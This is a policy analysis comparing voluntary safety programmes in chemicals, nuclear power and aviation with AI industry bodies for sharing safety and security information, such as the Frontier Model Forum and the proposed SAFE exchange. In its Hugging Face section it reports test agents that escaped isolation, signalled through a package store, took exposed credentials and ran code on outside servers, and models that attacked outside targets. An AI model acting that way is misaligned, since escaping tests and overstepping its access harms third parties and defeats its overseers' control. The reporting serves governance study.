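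C2 ISAC planned to begin operations in June 2026 with all of its founders on the board, so the number of members will be a poor measure of its progress. A better measure would be how many serious incidents each founder reports to the other seven, and how soon after discovery. The founders could collect those figures from the first month. The announcement includes no terms for smaller carriers to join, although attackers can use a small carrier's network to reach a large one's customers.

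## Voluntary safety programmes in the chemical, nuclear and aviation industries

The chemical, nuclear and airline industries have run voluntary safety programmes for decades. Outsiders can count some of the harm these programmes aim to reduce, such as toxic emissions, reactor shutdowns and crashes, whereas cybersecurity alliances seldom measure whether they prevent attacks. The three industries also rewarded members differently and varied widely in how they treated those who fell short.

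### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident also damaged the reputation of uninvolved chemical companies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes emerged only in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe.

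The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what a company had to manage but not how clean it had to be. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum size for them. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

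Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider checked the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one by the time of the study, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

### Members' pollution compared with non-members'

King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. They studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size and line of business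 that year.

After King and Lenox adjusted for size, sector, public visibility and current emissions, members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members' scores. This gap was statistically significant but small, since scores typically varied between firms by about 0.8. King and Lenox also compared firms before and after they joined or left, and found no significant difference. However, few firms changed status after 1990, so this comparison used little data.

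Before 1990, the association's members and other chemical firms reduced their emissions at similar rates. Non-members' annual rate of improvement then rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while doing no better than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members improve by drawing public attention to them.

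Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the two groups differ in ways researchers cannot see. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join Responsible Care, which would also enrol its Louisiana plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

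Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline.

The size of the effect is less certain than this figure suggests. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found increases in air pollution, of 7 to 9 per cent, in only some versions of the analysis. The unadjusted figures in that draft favour the programme, since members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year, against 2.6 per cent for other plants. Dirtier plants may have had more easy cuts to make, and new federal standards required reductions from plants that emitted the most hazardous air pollutants. The adjusted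 result also assumes that a firm's plants don't learn from each other. If Dow used a technique from a New Jersey plant at one in Louisiana, the instrument would no longer separate the effect of membership from the effect of the technique. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used statistical tests to check this assumption.

Together, the studies give good reason to doubt that Responsible Care reduced members' pollution in its first decade. The evidence that it made pollution worse is weaker.

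### How a shared reputation attracts the wrong members

If outsiders treat every member of a programme as average, joining makes a company with a poor record look better but does little for one with a good record, and may even make it look worse. The programme is then prone to adverse selection, meaning that it attracts companies with poor records. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both this problem and moral hazard, in which members reduce their efforts once they have the benefits of membership.

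In 1990, members of Responsible Care emitted more than expected for their size and sector and tended to operate in dirtier sectors. They were also larger, more focused on chemicals and better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which companies or brands they recognized. These differences do not show that Responsible Care attracted polluters, because the first participants already belonged to the trade association, which traces its origins to 1872 and originally aimed to protect its members from harmful regulation.

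Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test. They too were dirtier relative to their sectors than companies that stayed out, although the correlation was weaker. Some may have joined to deflect criticism and others to get help, since the association ran workshops on pollution control that could teach poor performers the most. If adverse selection were severe, clean companies would leave as the label lost its value. King and Lenox found no sign of this, and the companies that left also tended to be dirtier than non-members.

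### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care appears to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first.

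A likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbours. A company therefore has reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. Members of an AI alliance might similarly act on warnings about attacks that would cost them money, but not necessarily on warnings about harm to the public.

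When Lenox's findings received attention in 2002, the industry replied that it had already changed the programme, citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, all members had to obtain outside certification.

Two studies compared members with non-members before and after that change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification might still have had an effect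 too small for these studies to detect, or companies might have improved before the deadline.

Certification may also have checked the wrong thing, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing emissions without confirming that emissions have fallen. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with outside pressure, from governments or campaigners, to discipline members. Responsible Care added the checks, but the two studies contain no evidence that they were enough.

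### Nuclear plants inspected by their peers

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 showed American utilities that an accident at one company's reactor could endanger the future of all of them. Later that year, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) describes an extraordinary transformation in nuclear safety after the accident and treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation.

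In a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, INPO says that its teams inspect each plant against standards that often exceed federal requirements. The teams include specialists from other utilities. The utility receives a written report and a numerical rating, and INPO checks that it corrects the weaknesses. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, reports that INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry. The companies that lend them also benefit, because these employees return knowing how other plants solve the same problems.

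INPO does not make its plant ratings public, but it has shown chief executives each other's ratings at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant does badly has to face other executives whose businesses that plant puts at risk, and who understand nuclear operations well enough to dismiss a weak excuse.

If a utility does not respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive approaches the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. INPO can eventually suspend the utility's membership. A poor evaluation can also raise a utility's insurance rates. Utilities that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer, have authorized INPO to share their evaluation reports with the insurer, which checks them for problems that could affect whether it will cover the utility.

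Utilities also face a threat from the regulator, the NRC, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (cited in King and Lenox). INPO tells a utility about any matter the utility must report by law, and if the utility does not report a violation, INPO makes sure the NRC hears of it. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice chosen to disclose its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

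The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticized its management for years before the NRC shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and senior executives left. Without the shutdown, the company might have kept ignoring INPO's criticism.

INPO otherwise keeps its reports confidential. Members may not share them with outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and members try to keep INPO documents out of lawsuits. Plant staff can therefore speak candidly to inspectors, but people living near a badly rated plant cannot find out its rating.

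### What INPO achieved

INPO reports that American nuclear plants were performing at record levels at the end of 2024. The median plant could produce more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, and radiation doses and industrial accident rates were near their lowest ever. But INPO says the industry is finding it difficult to meet its goal of halving the number of consequential events from the 2021 level. Emergency shutdowns also rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

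Researchers cannot easily tell how much of the long-term improvement INPO caused, because every American company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it throughout, leaving no comparable group of American non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep their reactors running. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that associated INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The finding is plausible, but modelling does not make up for the lack of a comparison group.

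Lochbaum (2008), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that INPO's enforcement had failed at several plants. One was Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that corrosion had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's lid. INPO's standards are stricter than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the NRC's must already have fallen below INPO's. Lochbaum reasoned that effective enforcement by INPO would have stopped the decline earlier. His cases show that the system can fail badly, but not how many declines it stopped.

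The reluctance of new reactor companies to join is better evidence about incentives than the utilities' long record. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers, according to Camacho. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said start-ups question any expense that does not directly help them make money.

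These companies have much the same stake in public trust as the utilities, since an accident at any reactor could ruin them. But most have no reactor to inspect, so they would pay for membership now and benefit only later, if their designs are ever built. Utilities can recover some of the cost of membership by avoiding emergency shutdowns, but a company with only a design can't. One such shutdown can cost an operating plant about $10 million, according to INPO's Jeff Place.

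TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO in July 2026. TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026) says that it joined as an operating member to support its first plant, Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming. One company is little evidence, but the timing fits with membership becoming worthwhile as a plant approaches operation. Insurers may strengthen that incentive for other companies, since they use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

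The NRC plans to reduce its own inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends partly on the inspections, reducing them could weaken it.

### Protecting pilots who report mistakes

Aviation's best-known reporting scheme also followed a disaster. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no routine way to pass the warning to other airlines.

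The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. The FAA pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA receives and analyzes the reports and removes the names.

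A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or licence suspension if the FAA later pursues the violation. The pilot keeps a dated receipt as proof. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it excludes pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the report as evidence for a penalty, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

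Pilots receive the protection only if they report, which gives them a reason to do so. The FAA gives up little by offering it, because the agency often would not have learned of the mistake otherwise. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others now send in about 100,000 reports a year, and have sent roughly two million in total.

The reports are more useful for learning how something went wrong than for measuring how often things go wrong. People may report more because they trust NASA or want protection, so a high or rising number of reports does not mean that flying is dangerous or becoming more dangerous.

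### How airlines pool their data

Airlines exchange information through a separate programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA launched in 2007. They contribute safety reports from their employees and recordings of each aircraft's speed, height and position on routine flights. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, combines the data and removes information that would identify an airline or its crews.

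An airline that gets three ground-proximity warnings in a year on a particular approach might dismiss them as chance. If ten other airlines had similar warnings there, the combined data would point to a problem with the approach itself. ASIAS also lets an airline compare its rate of such events with the industry average without seeing a named competitor's results.

More than 40 airlines take part, and they operate nearly all American commercial flights. The FAA has agreed not to use the data for punishment, except for crimes and deliberate acts. An airline therefore gives up little by contributing and receives a benchmark it could not calculate alone.

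American airline safety improved greatly over the same decades. The FAA credits a joint team of government and industry experts with helping to reduce the risk of death in commercial aviation by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a scheduled American passenger flight killed more than one person.

ASIAS began only in 2007, so it cannot explain most of the earlier decline. Aircraft also got better systems for warning pilots of terrain and other traffic, engines became more reliable, and after 2009 Congress and the FAA tightened the rules on pilots' experience and rest. Nearly every airline takes part, so researchers again lack a comparison group. Fatal crashes are so rare that several years without one could be partly luck.

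The January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport, which killed 67 people, showed that collecting warnings is not enough to prevent accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that airliners and helicopters there had passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Voluntary reports had also described such encounters. Although this information was available before the crash, the FAA had not removed the danger.

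### Comparing the three industries

| | Chemicals: Responsible Care | Nuclear power: INPO | Aviation: reporting to NASA and ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Bhopal, 1984, and falling public trust | Three Mile Island, 1979 | TWA crash, 1974, for reporting to NASA; no single disaster for ASIAS |
| Member-only benefits | Shared reputation, workshops | Inspections by experts, private ratings, help for weak plants, effect on insurance rates | Protection from penalties for people who report; industry benchmarks for airlines |
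| Verification | Self-assessment at first; outside certification from 2005 | Regular inspections by INPO staff and peers | NASA may question the reporter; flight recordings provide a check on airlines |
| Sanction | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Pressure from peers and boards, higher insurance costs, suspension | Silence forfeits protection; airlines can lose access to pooled data |
| State pressure | Environmental law and the threat of more | NRC licences, inspections and shutdowns | FAA licences and penalties |
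| Measured result | No sign of lower pollution, probably fewer accidents, no clear effect of certification | Better plant performance, but no comparison group | Far fewer deaths, but many other causes and no comparison group |

Pressure on organizations best explains how these programmes began. Responsible Care, INPO and the pilots' reporting system all followed disasters that had made an industry's problems public. Pressure is a weaker explanation for the growth of ASIAS, which came during one of the safest periods in airline history. Airlines could see what they received for their data, and the FAA had limited the legal risk of providing it.

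Responsible Care shows the risk of relying on benefits alone. Its members valued their shared reputation, but that benefit did not depend on their performance. INPO's insurance link and private ratings are better incentives for compliance because they do depend on performance. A certificate for AI companies, such as Kurishita's "Trusted Domain" status, could also encourage compliance if a company can lose it, but otherwise it could have the same weakness as Responsible Care.

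Pilots' reporting to NASA supports the explanation that legal risks hold back people who would otherwise cooperate. But the protection pilots get for reporting is valuable only because the FAA can punish them. If the FAA stopped enforcing its rules, reporting would be less risky for pilots, but they would also have less reason to do it.

No law required organizations to join these programmes, which counts against the view that only compulsion works. But nuclear and aviation regulators already controlled who could operate, so companies that declined to join still faced binding rules. The chemical association relied most on its members' goodwill, and its programme has the weakest record on the outcome most visible to the public.

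### What RAND recommends for AI security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, examined seven American regimes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also drew on interviews with experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. It found that a regime needs clear requirements, verification, enforcement, and an institution with enough authority and expertise. Where one of these was weak, compliance was less widespread and security had more gaps.

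They then described four ways to protect advanced AI systems from theft and misuse and judged the likely results of each.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry-led consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
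| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Joining the consortium would be voluntary, but members would have to follow its rules. A developer would register its model, assess its own security and undergo an outside audit. A committee would review the result and list certified developers in a public registry. Members would also have to report incidents and scan regularly for weaknesses. If a developer fell short, the consortium could order corrections, suspend or withdraw its certificate, and publicize the failure.

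Mitch and colleagues expect companies to have weak incentives to join such a consortium, mainly the reputational risk of lacking a certificate. The consortium might therefore set lenient standards to avoid driving companies away. However, companies might follow rules they helped write more willingly than rules imposed by a government, and their engineers would know which controls were practical. Mitch and colleagues leave the choice of regime to policymakers. Government-led regimes may be justified if policymakers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, while a lower estimate of the risk may favour industry-led ones.

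The ratings are informed judgements, since nobody has tried the four approaches on AI developers. Responsible Care's record supports the low rating for the consortium, which would offer a similar reputational reward and use outside auditors. The consortium would at least threaten to expose members who failed, which Responsible Care did not do in the 1990s. That threat would matter only if customers or investors cared and the consortium was willing to embarrass the companies that funded it.

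INPO is a more attractive model, but it would be harder to copy. It has 22 members, and utilities traditionally sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so they could help one another without losing customers. Leading AI developers are also few, but they compete for the same customers and engineers. Thousands of organizations run AI systems built by others, and they look more like the chemical industry. Airlines compete too, but the safety data they share is mainly about flying, whereas a report on an AI failure may reveal how the product works.

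AI developers also generally have no equivalent of a pilot's or reactor operator's licence, and a government cannot reward those without one for reporting by promising not to suspend it. It could protect them from lawsuits or fines, and insurers could charge members less, but these rewards would work only if laws or contracts exposed companies to such costs.

The hazards also differ. Attackers change their methods when defenders do, whereas a mountain near an airport stays in place after pilots learn about it. Reactors run for decades, which gives inspectors time to understand them, but AI developers replace models within months, so an annual audit could certify a model that its developer no longer sells.

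King and Lenox could detect the weakness of Responsible Care only because federal law required chemical plants, including those of non-members, to report their emissions every year. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers do not publish comparable figures for the harm their systems cause. An alliance that wanted outsiders to test its results would therefore have to agree on what to count before it recruited members, and persuade some non-members to count it too.

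## Bodies through which AI companies share safety and security information

None of the alliances AI companies have formed so far publishes figures of that kind, so outsiders have to judge them from announcements, testimony and news reports. Much of that information comes from the members. Several of the arrangements exist only as plans or drafts.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share | Status in early December 2026 |
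|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI developers | Weaknesses in models, threats and dangerous capabilities | Sharing since March 2025 |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 100 companies and other organizations | Open-source security tools; incident reports, if its SAFE proposal goes ahead | Tools available; no sign that SAFE is operating |
| AI-ISAC | AI companies, infrastructure operators and government | Threat intelligence | Proposed in July 2025; no launch announced |
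| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, AI developers and infrastructure operators | Software flaws that AI models find | Starting up |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Incident reports, under common standards | Planned |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic and organizations it selects | Access to a restricted model | Operating |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that launched in July 2023, has the longest record. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum spent about a year working out with their experts and lawyers what the companies could tell one another, and in March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

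- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, including who is responsible and how they work;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The Forum began by sharing information its members could disclose with little disadvantage, briefing researchers at other firms on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat reports. Capabilities of concern are harder to disclose, because a developer that warns five rivals that its unreleased model can break into networks also reveals how far its research has progressed.

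The agreement is meant to reduce that cost by limiting what recipients can do with the information. They may use it only for safety and security, for example to test models, improve safeguards or prepare for incidents. A company that learns how to break a rival's model can strengthen its own, but it can't use the weakness in a sales pitch. The limit is harder to enforce in research, because engineers can't forget what a competitor's model can do.

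The only public evidence that the agreement works comes from the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It also reports that they had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete security improvements across member firms.

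These claims are plausible, since the six companies face many of the same attackers. But the Forum has not identified the improvements, counted the reports or said how many came from each member. One company could be supplying most of the information, as happened with the government's AIS programme in 2024. The Forum also depends on its members' support, so it has a reason to describe their cooperation favourably.

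News reports in 2026 said that members had also shared signs that rivals were copying their models through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Distillation has many legitimate uses, but a rival can also do it on a large scale in breach of the teacher's terms of service. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that the copy gains abilities without the original's safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

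Copying also threatens the members' revenue, so they have a commercial reason to cooperate against it. If a rival spreads its queries across several companies' models, each company might see too few to recognize the pattern. Sharing what they observed could expose the rival, and members would have to reveal little beyond having been targeted. Self-interest explains this kind of sharing more easily than most, so it is weak evidence that the same companies would tell each other about accidents.

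Legal uncertainty may hinder sharing even here. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and thought guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also urged policymakers to favour useful information, which AIS lacked, over volume.

The Forum hopes to extend sharing to non-member companies, starting with other developers of advanced models, but in May it still described this as future work. The expansion would test whether newcomers will share failures with a group whose members already know each other.

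### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI internally tested its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it reduced the safeguards against such activity and tried to isolate the models from the internet. In *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, Rai describes how the agents escaped. They used an internal store of software packages as a message board. They also exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to reach the internet, where one agent found exposed credentials for Hugging Face. Using these credentials and several vulnerabilities, the agents were able to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

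Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and announced it the next day. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

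The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July, between those two announcements, with about two dozen founding members. It had more than 120 members a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it. Members include Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face, security companies and large businesses that use AI, such as Visa. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have not joined.

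Their absence does not prove they are unwilling to share safety information. The alliance also campaigns for open models, which anyone can download and modify, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls such models "foundational to secure AI". A company that sells access to closed models might object to that position and still report its failures elsewhere. But OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open models. Although OpenAI and Google did not become members, they did sign the open letter that led to the alliance, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Tech.eu.

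So far, members have mainly contributed software. Microsoft supplied a tool for probing AI systems for weaknesses, and Amazon supplied a language for writing rules about who can do what in a system. These tools are open source, so outsiders can use them too, and they give organizations little reason to join. Contributors may gain more than other members if customers adopt their software. The alliance also offers members a chance to shape guidance for regulators.

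The software company GitLab joined in October. Its stated reason, in *Building AI security in the open* (2026), is that AI security is strongest when a broad community can inspect and improve it. GitLab also describes membership as an extension of work it already does in public, and much of the code it mentions was already available. Joining therefore required little change, and the announcement let GitLab advertise its approach to security. This doesn't make its stated reason insincere, but the decision would be very different for a company with something to hide.

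### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August, the alliance published a draft for an incident-reporting system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped write it. Members would have to report what their own agents had done wrong, which is much more demanding than contributing code.

Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report cases in which an AI system enters another organization's system without permission or breaches confidential information. They would also report certain near misses and any agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks authorization. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an operator could not leave out a break-in on the grounds that the agent believed it was in a simulation.

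Members would have to keep the evidence needed to reconstruct an incident, such as the agent's instructions, its permissions and a record of the tools it used. They would then follow a timetable, which combines the details reported by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
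| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, if security, legal and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls. It might also publish tests and detection rules that anyone could use. Government agencies could observe but not control it, and no single vendor would control its findings.

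The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's reporting system for pilots as a model. SAFE would copy its confidentiality and its emphasis on learning over blame, but would offer no safe harbor like the protection from penalties that pilots get for reporting. A company that reported a failure would therefore create a detailed record of it without gaining legal protection. The company would also be expected to publish an account within 30 days, whereas NASA removes pilots' names.

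Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares an agent's logs to an aircraft's flight recorder. Such logs are more like the airlines' pooled flight data than NASA's system, which relies on people choosing to report. But however complete a member's logs are, SAFE can analyze them only if the member hands them over.

Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But the proposal was new, and the two companies whose agents had just broken out of their tests were not members. Companies can support such a proposal most easily when they don't expect to have to file an embarrassing report.

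In early September, the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Neither the alliance nor the Linux Foundation appears to have announced since then that members have adopted the rules or filed a report, so the deadlines are best read as a proposal rather than any company's current practice.

### Government channels

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI threats across all critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. The plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

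Seven months later, in February 2026, a memo about the center was still in draft, and Nick Andersen, a CISA official, said he knew of no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, officials were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership and wanted to avoid duplicating private efforts. The center does not appear to have launched since.

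Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that companies would not later feel they needed a separate group. By the end of September, the Open Secure AI Alliance had drafted its own exchange and three leading developers were planning a standards body. The delay may not have caused either project, but an AI-ISAC would now have to offer companies something that these bodies and the Frontier Model Forum do not.

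In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the center for the information technology industry, objected to the plan for a separate AI ISAC. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing. Its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated groups, and the government can send information through existing channels. Meserole also favours strengthening existing channels over building new institutions.

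Both speak for organizations that a new center might compete with, but their argument is sound for ordinary attacks. A bank needs to know about a convincing fraudulent email whether or not a language model wrote it, and the financial ISAC knows banks better than an AI center would. The argument is weaker when an AI system causes the incident by itself, because only the developer can explain why its agent ignored the limits of a test. Existing ISACs could handle such cases if AI developers joined them and reported their failures, but a new center could not guarantee that developers would do so either.

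Gold Eagle, which President Trump created by executive order, is the closest thing to a federal group linking AI developers with essential services. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it. AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can check and repair them. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle collects reports of these flaws, removes duplicates, confirms the flaws are real and coordinates repairs with software vendors and operators of critical infrastructure.

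Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, but it can save developers from searching the same software twice and show a water company which repairs to make first. The flaws are usually in someone else's product, so the company that reports one gets credit for finding it. Gold Eagle therefore avoids the main disincentive that SAFE faces, but it does little to reveal failures in the AI systems themselves.

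On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and ways for infrastructure operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CISA, the government agency with the most experience of such operators, was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

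Developers can also make separate arrangements with individual governments. Many have voluntary channels with the US government, and in October Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that covers incident response, among other things. A company may prefer such arrangements because it can choose who learns about a failure and need not tell competitors. But a government that hears from only one company may not recognize that others have had the same problem. Private channels can also weaken an alliance by giving companies an alternative to it.

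### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own AI standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks began before 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

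Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They are modeling it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not explained how it would enforce those standards.

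The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American brokers generally have to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. Membership of the Authority would be voluntary, and there would be no government oversight under the current plan. The Authority would be more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, unless it could impose serious penalties or governments and customers began to require membership.

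The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. They may have wanted oversight to guarantee that their rivals would follow the rules too, or to create rules that smaller competitors would find hard to meet.

Some influential people suspect that safety rules serve as a barrier to entry. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has described the leading developers' safety campaign as a strategy for locking out competitors. The post argues that the largest companies already have the safety teams and auditors that the White House accord calls for. If lawmakers made the accord's terms law, new companies would bear most of the added cost.

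If an alliance required testing, auditing and reporting that cost $10 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it on this work, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20 per cent. The start-up's difficulty would give the large developer a reason to join and support the rules, but the public shouldn't want an alliance to provide that benefit. Applying the rules only above a certain level of capability or risk would reduce this effect, provided the incumbents didn't choose the level.

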